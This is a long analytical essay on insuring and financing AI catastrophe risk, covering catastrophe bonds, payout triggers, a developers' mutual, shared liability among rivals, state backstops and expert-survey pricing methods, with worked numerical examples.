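
The paper proves that R falls as μ rises, so a developer pays less if investors expect its system to do more good. It also proves that R rises with s as long as μ is above τ, so a developer pays more if its system is harder to predict. The exception would be a system that investors expect to cause a disaster on average, and the paper assumes that nobody would allow or buy such a system.

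The following illustration uses the same a and r.

| | μ | s | τ | p | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.074 |
| Higher expected impact | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.7% | 1.052 |
| Less predictable system | 0 | 1.5 | −4 | 6.5% | 1.176 |
| Narrower trigger | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.25% | 1.045 |

Both propositions are correct but fairly weak, since they amount to saying that investors want more money when they think a loss is more likely. The paper says its model shows how markets can govern AI risks. But the model includes an investor's choice and not a developer's, so it cannot show how much safer a developer would become in response to a higher price.

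The model also fits actual prices poorly. At p = 2% it gives a spread of 3.8 percentage points, about 1.9 times the expected loss. This multiple rises with p in the model, but Bodoff and Gan found that it falls in the real market. Raising a to 2.3 brings the spread to nearly 10 points, in line with Reti and Weil's coupon, but then no bond with a payout chance above about 9% could sell. However, Artemis reports that in the second quarter of 2026 investors bought a class of the hurricane bond Hestia Re with an expected loss of 13.09%, for a spread of 26%. The model probably fits poorly because its investor puts everything into one bond, while real investors hold many.

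For the same reason, the model leaves out any link between an AI disaster and the investor's other holdings. Including that link would raise the price, because a loss hurts an investor more when the rest of the portfolio is falling too.

A more serious omission is what the developer privately knows. The paper assumes that even the developer doesn't know the true distribution of impacts, and argues that disclosure reduces s and so makes the bond cheaper. That is true of reassuring disclosures, but a test showing that a model can help people attack power grids would raise investors' estimate of p. A developer that expects bad results has a financial reason not to run the test, or not to publish the results.

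Private knowledge could also drive safer companies out of the market. If one developer has a 1% chance of a disaster, another has 3%, and investors can't tell them apart, both will pay a price based on a 2% risk. The safer company may find this too expensive and leave, and investors should then charge the other one for a 3% risk. Reti and Weil's index partly addresses this problem, if it can distinguish between the two companies.

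### Letting issuers write the trigger

Papyshev and colleagues would let each developer define the event that triggers a payout from its own bond. They argue that outsiders can't foresee every way an AI system might misbehave, and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. If a developer's definition were too narrow, too lenient or too vague, investors would demand a higher return or refuse to buy the bond.

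This argument works for vague triggers, since investors dislike uncertainty about whether they will lose their money. Under the paper's model, the opposite is true for narrow triggers. Moving the threshold from −4 to −6 cuts the chance of a payout from 1.8% to 0.25% and lowers the return that investors require (last row of the table). Investors like narrow triggers because the bonds pay out less often, and the developer likes them because the bonds cost less. Future victims lose, and they have no part in the sale.

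Under the proposal, accredited auditors would also judge whether a trigger is credible and give weak ones a poor rating. But investors only need to know how likely they are to lose their money, so a poor rating for a trigger that hardly ever pays need not raise the price the company pays for cover. Regulators could address this by setting a minimum standard for the trigger, particularly if they make the bonds compulsory. Another solution would be an indemnity trigger like PG&E's, which pays whatever the company turns out to owe. Nobody would have to foresee how the accident will happen, but victims would have to wait for the courts.

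The AI risk bond would pay victims directly from escrow. According to the proposal, this would avoid long lawsuits. It would protect the money from the developer's other creditors, but somebody would still have to decide who counts as a victim and how much each should get.

### Who loses when the bond pays

Catastrophe bonds may create moral hazard, because investors lose their principal after a disaster while the developer does not. How much this matters depends on the size of the accident.

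A developer worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of harm loses everything with or without a $500 million bond, so the bond doesn't make it less careful about an accident of that size. If it causes $500 million of harm, it would have to pay the whole sum without the bond and might pay nothing with it. The bond therefore weakens the developer's incentive to be careful most for accidents it could have paid for.

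Unfortunately, this is also the cover that developers are most likely to buy voluntarily, because it protects their own money, while cover for harm beyond their assets mainly protects victims. A regulator that required bonds could largely avoid this problem by setting the attachment point close to what a developer can pay. But it would need to know that amount, which could change within days for a company whose value depends on future profits.

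The bond therefore affects how careful firms are about large accidents mainly through the coupon, and it is unclear whether Reti and Weil's surcharge would be large enough to make them more careful.

Beazley's late-2025 bonds give a rough idea of how much a developer would save by reducing its risk. Investors charged 7% for an expected loss of 0.82% and 10.5% for 2.05%, or about 2.8 points of spread for each additional point of expected loss. If, as in Shavell's setting, $200 million of extra testing would cut a developer's yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, the developer would save about $14 million a year on a $500 million bond. The bond would have to be about $7 billion for a year's saving to cover the testing.

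At the bond sizes Reti and Weil expect at first, the effect would be tiny. For a developer with $100 million of cover, improving from a 14% coupon to a 10% coupon would save $4 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every hour in the first half of 2026.

A public Catastrophic Risk Index score might influence developers even without a bond. Customers could ask about it, and regulators could investigate companies that scored badly. INPO's grades embarrass nuclear executives in front of their colleagues even though the public never sees them, and the index could have a similar effect.

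### Gaming the index

Reti and Weil compare their index to a credit rating, but credit ratings can suffer from conflicts of interest. Issuers paid the agencies that gave top grades to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Developers would presumably fund the index, directly or through a consortium, and would benefit financially from better scores.

Papyshev and colleagues propose several safeguards against this conflict of interest. A neutral body would assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, so that developers could not choose a friendly one. Auditors could not sell consulting services to the companies they audit. An oversight board would have a random sample of reports reviewed and would punish bias or incompetence.

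These rules would make favouritism harder, but a developer could still honestly pass the tests while neglecting whatever the tests leave out. California's safety certificates for utilities had this weakness. Southern California Edison held one when its lines started the Eaton fire. Papyshev and colleagues say that auditors can certify only a company's risk management and cannot predict what its systems will do.

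Credit ratings are also easier to test than a safety index would be. Companies default every year, so anyone can check whether low-rated ones default more often. AI catastrophes are too rare for a similar check. The index could be tested against smaller incidents instead, but a company that is good at preventing ordinary errors is not necessarily good at preventing a disaster.

The nuclear insurer NEIL uses safety grades from INPO, the industry's safety body, in setting its prices. Some of INPO's inspectors work for other nuclear operators, which would share the cost of an accident, but the organizations behind an AI index would lose little money if they gave a dangerous developer a good score.

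### Collateral without pooling

An insurer needs much less money than the combined limits of its policies, because most policyholders will not have a loss in the same year. Suppose it sells 100 policies of $100 million each, and each has an independent 1% chance of a total loss. $500 million would cover every claim in all but about one year in 1,870. Fully collateralized bonds for the same risks would tie up $10 billion.

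Papyshev and colleagues raise this objection, asking what a bond offers that a company could not get by setting aside its own money. They reply that pooling works badly for rare and severe AI failures, and that collateral guarantees payment when an insurer might be insolvent. The point about pooling is strong if many customers use the same few models, since their losses would occur together. Investors also provide some pooling, because they can hold a little AI risk alongside many hurricane and earthquake bonds.

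It is harder to show that a catastrophe bond is better than a company's own money. Suppose a developer puts $500 million of its own in a trust that earns 4% a year, while its shareholders expect 15% on money invested in the business. The trust costs it 11% a year in lost returns, or $55 million, which is about what Reti and Weil's coupon would cost for the same cover. Victims would be equally well protected, and the developer would have more reason to be careful, because it would lose the $500 million in a disaster, rather than the bond's investors.

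A bond makes more sense for a company that cannot spare the cash, or that could earn far more than 15% by investing it in computing. Some frontier developers may be in this position while they are growing quickly. For a company as rich as Google, depositing its own money would probably be better, at least for the few hundred million dollars of cover these proposals would supply at first.

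## Proposals for an AI industry mutual and a state backstop

AI developers could insure one another instead of selling their risk to investors. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue for a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. They doubt that liability law is enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers rather than an expert investigation of what went wrong. Other proposals would make a bankrupt developer's rivals pay what it owes, or have the state insure developers for a fee. None of these schemes has been implemented.

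### A mutual owned by developers

Each developer would pay the mutual a premium based on how much work it does and how risky that work is. No single member would control the board, which Trout considers the main advantage over a captive.

The mutual would also have a reason to pay for research that no member would fund alone. Suppose a new way of monitoring AI systems costs $50 million to develop and would cut the expected losses of each of five developers by $20 million. No developer would pay for it alone, because it would bear the whole cost while its rivals got most of the benefit. A mutual that insured all five would save $100 million in expected losses.

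In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare an AI industry mutual to the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged its members to build in brick. Fire spreads from house to house, so members had reason to care how their neighbours built. AI developers have a similar reason to care about each other's safety because they share a reputation, and a disaster at one could turn the public and regulators against them all.

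An insurer has money at stake, which an auditor usually does not. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument for compulsory liability insurance and cites the car insurers that fund independent crash tests because they pay for the crashes. In a mutual, the money at stake would belong to the other developers. They understand the technology better than any insurance company, but they may go easy on a rival that will soon be inspecting them.

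In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues place the mutual in a hypothetical tower of coverage, in which private layers would pay first and the government would absorb the excess. The size of each layer is only illustrative. Conventional insurers would contribute expertise but not most of the money. Catastrophe bonds would probably supply a small share of the cover, as they do in the cyber insurance market, where their share is about 0.5%.

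Trout and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent for the state's layer, saying that under it the government pays for losses above the industry's share. But the Act has provided no government layer for large reactors since 1982, so the AI proposal would commit the state to more than the Act now does for them. In return, the government could demand premiums, security measures and more openness from developers. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether an AI model helps people build weapons, which no private evaluator could produce.

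Trout, Kvist and Dattani work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if developers had to buy more of it. One other of the July report's 37 authors also works there. Most of the rest work for insurers, AI developers, universities or research groups, and they do not necessarily endorse all of the report's claims.

### Pools for businesses that use AI

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes mutual pools modelled on the shipping clubs. The members would be companies that sell or use AI agents, rather than frontier developers. Finance, healthcare and human resources would each have a pool, and membership would be compulsory above a set threshold, such as 10,000 AI-assisted employment decisions a year.

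A sector's pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim. All the pools would share the next $450 million, and outside reinsurers would cover anything above $500 million. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault. The pool could then recover the money from a negligent member, such as one that ignored a rule requiring a person to review the AI's decisions.

Leung and colleagues think member-owned insurers are the next plausible private step for sectors whose members face similar AI risks. These pools would have far more members than a developers' mutual, and enough ordinary claims to learn from. But sharing losses between sectors works well only if their bad years come at different times. A bank, a hospital and a recruiter may all use the same model, and one fault in it could empty all three sectors' pools at once. The pools would then depend on reinsurance against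 a risk that insurers are now trying to exclude.

### Making rivals pay what one developer cannot

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would owe the rest. It applies the idea behind American insurance guaranty associations, which pay many of the policyholders' claims when an insurer in their state fails and collect the money from the surviving insurers.

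Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated by a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Suppose developer A causes $100 billion of harm and can pay $40 billion, and developers B, C and D have risk scores of 50, 30 and 20.

| | Share of the excess | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | – | $40 billion |
| Developer B | 50% | $30 billion |
| Developer C | 30% | $18 billion |
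| Developer D | 20% | $12 billion |

If A has a 1% chance a year of causing this disaster, a precaution that halves the chance prevents $500 million of expected harm a year. A saves only $200 million of that, so under present law it would not spend $300 million on the precaution. With shared liability, its rivals save the other $300 million. B alone would save $150 million, so it could pay $120 million of the cost and A could pay the remaining $180 million. Both companies would then save more than they paid.

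Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices, hiring outside auditors and sharing tools that keep AI systems under control. They might also form a mutual to cover their new liability, as many large American law firms have done for malpractice claims even though they compete for clients.

Developers would have an incentive to watch their rivals, but acting on it would be hard. B cannot judge how dangerous A's next model is without seeing it, and the model may be A's most valuable secret. Nuclear operators let one another's staff inspect their plants, but a plant in Georgia loses little if an engineer from Illinois learns how it runs, while an AI developer could lose its lead if a rival inspected its model. Developers would probably have to send in independent inspectors and limit what the inspectors could report back.

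The bills could also ruin the companies that receive them. If D could not find $12 billion, it would fail too, and B and C might have to pay its share. Guaranty associations avoid such a series of failures by capping what an insurer owes each year, usually at 1% or 2% of its premiums. A similar cap for AI would protect the other developers, but victims would be paid late or not at all.

A might be less careful if others pay for its mistakes. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others should owe nothing until A has spent everything it can. A would then lose as much as it does today. Friedman also considers helping a developer before it fails, in case it is close to an important safety discovery or a less scrupulous company would buy its assets. That exception seems unwise because almost any failing AI company could make one of these claims. If the law did allow this exception, it could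 at least require the rescued company to repay the others over time.

The scheme also depends on courts finding developers liable. If A never owes the $100 billion, its rivals won't have to pay a share of it. A strict liability law like the bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would therefore make shared liability much more effective, and shared liability would supply some of the money that the bill lacks.

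### When insurance makes a firm safer

Insurance can make a company less careful, so a mutual needs to do more than share losses. In Trout's 2025 paper, the effect of insurance on safety depends first on how distorted a company's incentives are before it buys coverage. If the company already bears the full cost of its accidents, insurance can hardly improve its incentives. But if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, is racing its competitors or is run by overconfident people, it takes too little care, and an insurer has room to improve its behavior. Safety then improves only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions outweigh the caution lost by being insured.

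Studies of pollution insurance fit this account. Insurance seems to have improved safety for large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but to have made companies less careful or helped only slightly with small, frequent spills. Trout concludes that insurance for AI developers should focus on catastrophes too.

How much insurers improve safety also depends on their type. Nearly all the best-known cases involve mutuals, whose members know the business and put pressure on one another. Insurers with a monopoly may also invest more in prevention, because competitors cannot take the customers they have made safer. Trout thinks the worst arrangement is a national compensation fund like the American one for oil spills. That fund is financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful oil companies pay the same rate as careless ones.

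However, a monopoly has a drawback if developers are liable only for negligence. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could reduce its claims by keeping everyone's standards low, and research into better safeguards might even cost it money by raising the standard. Strict liability removes this incentive because the insurer then pays for the harm regardless of the industry's usual practice.

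### Encouraging a mutual and threatening a compulsory pool

Trout recommends a law that would require a few frontier developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes. Policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction, and developers could not buy the cover from their own captive insurers. The alternative is to require many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm. Insurers would probably sell that cover, but they would exclude catastrophes where they could and spend little on preventing them.

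Larger policies would be hard to find. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit. Much above $500 million, cover would probably be unavailable. Large developers could afford $2 billion of cover if it were available. At the same rate, it would cost $120–200 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every two days in the first half of 2026.

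Lawmakers could then give developers two ways to comply. The more attractive is a mutual, which would return its surplus to them. If developers failed to form one, the government could require insurers to set up a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share a risk that none of them wants to cover alone. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual would, have a more hostile relationship with developers and invest less in preventing accidents.

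The threat might work on insurers as well as developers. Insurers do not want to be forced to cover AI catastrophes, so they would have good reason to help a mutual get started. But Trout's conditions would also require a qualifying insurer to have a high rating for financial strength, which a new mutual with a handful of members might struggle to earn.

Legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can price AI safety well enough to change how developers behave. Trout replies that even crude premiums, based on how much a company does and in which industries, would make the company pay more as its activity grows. An insurer can also require particular precautions without knowing exactly how much each reduces the risk, just as cyber insurers often refuse customers who do not use multi-factor authentication.

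### The state as insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed an earlier scheme without private insurers. The state would cover the damages developers owed after a disaster. Companies that train models using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run.

A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts would estimate how likely each one was. In the simplest version, the fee would be the estimated harm multiplied by its probability. If experts saw a 0.1% chance that a training run of a certain size would lead to a $100 billion disaster, the developer would pay $100 million before starting.

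The state could not compensate anyone for human extinction. For that risk, the fee would work only as a tax that makes dangerous training more expensive, which is still useful if the tax is roughly the right size.

Trout criticizes the fees that reactor operators once paid for government indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not reduce its fee by running the plant more safely. The AI fee that Trout recommends has some of the same weakness. It would be based on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it, and the sample survey question asks about any model trained with a given amount. Two developers with training runs of the same size would pay about the same, even if only one tested its model thoroughly. To reward the more careful developer, the survey would have to ask about each company separately.

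### How a survey can reward honest answers

The experts would include independent researchers and the developers themselves, who know the most about their own systems but also have the strongest reason to understate the risk. Nobody can check an estimate of a rare disaster by waiting for the result. Trout would therefore pay the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

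Everyone answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. Each answer then scores

ln(actual share who gave it ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose experts are asked whether a training run carries more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. Either 60% of them privately think so or only 20% do, and at the start the two cases seem equally likely. An expert who thinks "yes" takes that as a sign that others probably agree. By Bayes' rule, this expert gives the 60% case a 75% chance and predicts that half of the group will say yes. An expert who thinks "no" gives the 60% case a one-third chance and predicts that a third will say yes.

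If everyone else answers honestly, the scores are as follows. The average predictions do not quite add up to 100% because they are geometric means.

| | 60% think "yes" | 20% think "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for "yes" | 42.5% | 36.1% |
| Average prediction for "no" | 56.1% | 62.9% |
| Score for answering "yes" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for answering "no" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

An expert who thinks "yes" can expect 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59 = 0.11 points for saying so and −0.19 for saying "no". An expert who thinks "no" can expect 0.05 points for saying so and −0.28 for saying "yes". Both can expect a higher score if they answer honestly, even though nobody knows the true risk.

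An expert benefits from answering honestly only if they expect most of the others to do the same, so Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. The government would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and ban participants from running their own surveys of the experts just before the official one.

Developers would still have an incentive to understate the risk to lower their fees. If a false "no" cut a developer's fee by $1 million, each point would have to be worth more than about $3.3 million to make honesty the better choice in this example. Trout's other solution is to ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. All developers would save money if they all understated the risk, but each could raise its competitors' costs by telling the truth. It could raise them even more by exaggerating the risk, so the reward for honesty would have to outweigh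 that temptation as well.

The larger limitation is that the rule rewards experts for giving their sincere opinions, even when those opinions are wrong. If every expert overlooks a danger, the survey will produce a low fee and still pay them all. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing, though the available studies are consistent with the theory.

Some of the fees would go back to developers to fund safety research. Under a formula called quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the state supplies $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the state adds nothing. The formula therefore favours research that several developers find useful. A company could also get more state money by splitting its contribution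 among several fake contributors, so the state would have to check who was paying.

### A three-tier alternative

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a more conventional structure. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rarest and worst losses. The precedents include insurance for crops, medical malpractice, nuclear power and terrorism.

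Stetler's pool would cover recurring losses and leave catastrophes to the state, whereas the developers' mutual would cover catastrophes itself. Recurring losses are easier to insure, because the pool would soon have data on them and could survive a mistake in its prices. But developers already have good reason to prevent losses that they can afford to pay. If the state takes the catastrophes, rivals lose little when one of them causes a disaster, so they have less reason to watch one another. Stetler would rely partly on criteria for joining the programme, which could require safety measures directly. The structure could probably start sooner than a catastrophe mutual, but it would depend mostly on those criteria to prevent disasters.

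### Few members and one shared fault

A mutual normally works because many members pay premiums and few have losses. An AI mutual might have only five members. If each had $2 billion of cover and paid 5% of that in premiums each year, the mutual would need four years without claims to collect enough for one full payout.

Trout concedes that pooling works poorly for rare, severe risks. The argument for a mutual is that an insurer with much to lose will study the danger and try to prevent it. Having few members may even help, because the mutual can examine each one closely and no developer can assume that others will do the monitoring. This is a reasonable defence of the mutual as a safety body, but victims would still need money from another source.

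Members may also suffer losses at the same time. Developers build their models in similar ways, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat the others' too. Even a disaster caused by one developer could leave the rest unable to pay. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could cause a stock market sell-off and make credit scarce. Developers also share a reputation, which gives them a reason to watch one another but would make their shares fall just when the mutual or the law required them to pay. Japan's nuclear operators faced this problem after Fukushima and needed the state to advance the cash.

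Collecting more of the money before a disaster or letting members pay over many years would help. But if members pay over many years, somebody still has to pay victims in the meantime, and after a very large loss that would almost certainly be the state.

### Antitrust law, careful firms and new competitors

A mutual would let competitors agree on prices and safety rules, which antitrust law usually forbids or at least subjects to scrutiny. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act already exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The exemption does not cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily keep a developer out. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a court challenge but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Afroze wants a limited exemption for the sector pools.

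The most important agreements seem to need an explicit antitrust exemption. If members jointly decided to delay a powerful model until it passed certain tests, a court might not consider that the business of insurance. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers therefore seem somewhat willing to cooperate, but sharing research is much easier than letting a rival's insurer delay a product.

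Careful developers might also pay for careless ones. The proposals try to avoid this by charging riskier companies more, but the measures Friedman suggests mostly reflect a company's size. A developer that doubled its spending on testing would owe the same share unless it also used less computing power or sold less. A mutual could set fairer prices because its inspectors would see how each member worked, but it would also need a way to deal with a member that ignored its inspectors. If cover is compulsory, the mutual could shut down that member's frontier work by cancelling its cover. This would be a strong sanction, but it would give competitors an alarming amount of power over the member.

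New companies have the most to fear from an industry mutual. A start-up building its first frontier model would need cover from a mutual owned by its largest rivals, which could set standards that only a big company could afford. TNW's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports a similar warning from critics of AI regulation, who say safety rules could entrench OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because they have lawyers and security teams that start-ups lack.

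Trout replies that the present course is worse for small developers, because large ones can insure themselves through captives and leave everyone else without cover. The required cover could also grow with a company's activity, so that small developers would pay less. Those are good points, but a mutual with fair rules could still quietly delay approving newcomers. A right of appeal to a regulator would help. So would keeping the insurers' pool available as a second seller, though this would sacrifice some of the advantages Trout sees in a monopoly.

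### What the state's promise would cost

If the state pays for the worst disasters, developers may take more risks. Trout and colleagues reply that the state already bears the risk of such disasters, because no government could credibly refuse to help after one, and that an explicit promise at least lets it charge a premium and set conditions in advance. They add that federal indemnity for nuclear power has earned the government slightly more than it has cost. However, they call the terrorism programme a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has made people less careful.

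This argument is convincing for aid to victims but weaker for relief to developers, since a government can help victims and still let the company responsible go bankrupt. A backstop that paid victims directly, and only after the developer had lost everything, would give the developer little reason to be careless. Trout's 2024 indemnity is more likely to encourage carelessness, because it replaces the threat of a lawsuit with a fee, and a fee that is too low won't make the developer careful.

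Politics could easily make the fee too low. The surveyed experts would estimate the probability of a disaster, but the agency would still choose the questions, decide which training runs to cover and estimate the harm. If it valued a $100 billion disaster at $10 billion, the fee would fall by 90%, even if the experts answered honestly. Developers would lobby for a low estimate, and the public would hardly notice. Congress charges insurers nothing in advance for its terrorism backstop, so it may not insist on a full fee for AI.

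Congress may not offer a backstop before a disaster. Leung and colleagues rate a backstop as the option with the most capacity for extreme losses but the weakest political prospects, because no widespread AI loss has yet forced governments and insurers to act. After such a loss, lawmakers would be in a hurry and developers might be close to bankruptcy, so the terms would probably be generous.

A state backstop might also become permanent. Trout would write an expiry date into the 2024 scheme, or make developers take on more of the risk over time. The US terrorism insurance programme has shifted risk to insurers fairly well, and they now bear a much larger share than they did at first. But Congress meant that programme to be temporary and keeps renewing it.

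## Whether markets can price the tail risk of AI

A government can charge developers a fee without knowing whether the amount is right, but investors will take on AI's tail risk (the chance of rare, enormous losses) only at a price they accept. To work out that price, they need a clear definition of the disaster, an estimate of how likely it is, and some idea of how much the lost money would matter to them. Careful drafting can define the disaster, though the resulting payout trigger may be slow or narrow. The probability is much harder to estimate, and money becomes worthless in the very worst disasters.

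### How to build a fair spread

Take a one-year bond with a chance p of losing everything. An investor who cared only about the average result would accept a spread of p above the safe rate. Most investors want more if the loss would come when they are already short of money. Let m be how much they value a dollar in the disaster, compared with a dollar in an average year. The fair spread is then

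s = p × m.

If a bond has a 1% annual chance of total loss (p) and money is worth three times as much to the investor in the disaster (m), the spread is 3%. The investor earns an extra $3 a year on $100 and loses the $100 about once a century, but that loss hurts as much as losing $300 in an average year. Because the loss is total, p is also the expected loss, so m is also the bond's multiple.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to people who can consume less. If a disaster cuts an investor's consumption by a fraction d, then roughly

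m = (1 − d)^(−γ),

where a larger γ means a stronger dislike of risk. With γ = 2, a 1% fall in consumption gives an m of only 1.02, and it takes a 42% fall to reach 3. An earthquake hardly affects what investors on other continents can consume, so earthquake bonds should have multiples close to one.

In practice investors charge more. Dieckmann (2011) found spreads of two to three times the expected loss on bonds against windstorms, earthquakes and other natural catastrophes, and suggested that investors' consumption habits could explain the gap. Suppose an investor consumes $100,000 a year but is used to consuming $90,000. A 1% fall in consumption removes a tenth of the $10,000 above the habitual level. If only consumption above that level counts, m is 1.23 instead of 1.02. A stronger habit would raise m further.

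Investors may also distrust the modelled probability, or want to be paid for holding something that is hard to sell. A more realistic formula is

s = p* × m + k,

where p* is the investors' own estimate of the chance of loss and k is their charge for tying up the money.

An AI disaster would probably have a higher m than an earthquake because it would also lower share prices. According to Trout and colleagues, the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release.

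### Bonds that fail at the worst time

Investors do not always charge extra for the risk of losing money when the economy is doing badly. *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) examines layers of a pool of contracts that insure against defaults by large, creditworthy American companies. The most senior layer loses money only after losses have used up the layers below it. This happens only when a great many companies default at once, in a very bad recession.

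Credit ratings reflect how likely a layer is to default and how much its holders would recover, but not what else would be going wrong at the time. From 2004 to 2007, investors accepted about the same spread on senior layers as on ordinary company bonds with the same rating.

Coval and colleagues used stock market options to work out what the spread should have been. Option prices show what investors will pay today for a dollar they receive only if the market ends at a particular level. An investor who bought a layer rated AAA, the top rating, could have earned four to five times the spread by taking comparable risks with options. Senior layers still looked badly overpriced even when the calculation ruled out a market fall of more than 60% over five years.

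This kind of mistake also affects what sellers offer. Suppose two bonds each have a 1% chance of total loss. The first fails at random, so its m is 1, while the second fails only in a crash, when m is 4. Ignoring k, their fair spreads are 1% and 4%. If buyers look only at the chance of loss and accept a spread of 1.5% on either bond, sellers will want to issue as much of the second as they can.

Other economists dispute that senior layers were mispriced. *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?* presents a model of rare economic disasters that accounts for the prices of these layers before and during the financial crisis. But both sides agree that a bond's price should depend on the state of the economy when it fails, and an expected loss of 2% does not reflect this. Funds used to hurricane risk could therefore charge too little for an AI bond, even if its multiple is high by their usual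 standards.

### Did thinner records mean higher multiples?

The bonds in the earlier cases give some idea of what investors charge when they have little history to go on.

| Bond | Record of similar losses | What decides the payout | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, Class B | Few outbreaks | Public figures | 7.74% | 11.5% | 1.5 |
| Pandemic, Class A | Few outbreaks | Public figures | 3.57% | 6.9% | 1.9 |
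| Jamaica storms, 2026 | Long | Public measurements | 2.48% | 6.75% | 2.7 |
| Jamaica storms, 2024 | Long | Public measurements | 1.5% | 7% | 4.7 |
| Beazley cyber, late 2025, Class C | Short | Sponsor's losses | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| PG&E wildfire liability, 2018 | Short | Sponsor's losses | 1.01% | 7.5% | 7.4 |
| Beazley cyber, late 2025, Class A | Short | Sponsor's losses | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
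| Beazley cyber, first issue | Short | Sponsor's losses | 1.26% | 13% | 10.3 |
| Reti and Weil's proposed AI bond | None | Undecided | 2% (a guess) | 10–14% | 5–7 |

Bonds covering risks with little historical data did not always have high multiples, and the pandemic bonds had the lowest of all. Their high expected losses explain only part of this, because investors also asked for the fewest percentage points above the expected loss on these bonds. They asked for between 3.3 and 3.8 points on the pandemic bonds, 4.3 and 5.5 on Jamaica's, 6.5 on PG&E's and between 6.2 and 11.7 on Beazley's.

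The source of the information seems to matter as much as the length of the record. The pandemic payouts depended on public data, whereas PG&E and Beazley knew their own risks far better than any investor did. But a sponsor's inside knowledge alone doesn't make a bond expensive. Many storm bonds also pay according to the sponsor's own losses, yet ordinary catastrophe bonds had an average multiple of only 2.3 in spring 2026. The expensive bonds combined a short record with a sponsor that knew much more than the buyers, as an AI developer's bond would.

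The sample is only a handful of bonds, sold in different years, and investor demand was stronger in some years than in others. The multiples also don't show what investors were worried about. If PG&E's investors wanted 3 percentage points for tying up their money and valued a dollar after a big fire at 1.5 times the usual, a spread of 7.5% means they thought the expected loss was 3%, three times the modelled figure. If they believed the model, they must have charged much more for something other than the expected loss.

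The coverage from the pandemic bonds may have been too cheap, because COVID-19 caused losses on the bonds and in the stock market at the same time, and that combination calls for a high m.

### How little a quiet record proves

If the true chance of an AI disaster of the kind a bond covers is 1% a year, the probability of ten years without one is 90%. If the true chance is 5% a year, the probability is still 60%. Investors who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would need about 73 years without a disaster before the odds were 20 to 1 in favour of the 1% rate.

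AI systems will change during the life of one bond, let alone over 73 years. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 500 times longer over a three-year bond, but investors would have estimated the risk when they bought the bond.

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test AI systems directly instead of waiting for claims, much as companies pay friendly hackers to attack their networks. Test scores could help insurers tell careful customers from careless ones, but nobody has an established way to use them to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The underwriters who would have to make that estimate may also be too confident in their customers. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk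 adequately, while only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Surveys of researchers are little help in pricing a catastrophe bond for AI harms. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher who responded gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. That is about 1% a year if spread over ten years, or about 0.2% a year over 50 years. In another survey, the median forecast for when machines would reach human level was before 2050 among AI researchers and after 2070 among economists. A bond investor needs to know something closer to the chance that an AI system will cause $10 billion of damage next year, which neither survey covered.

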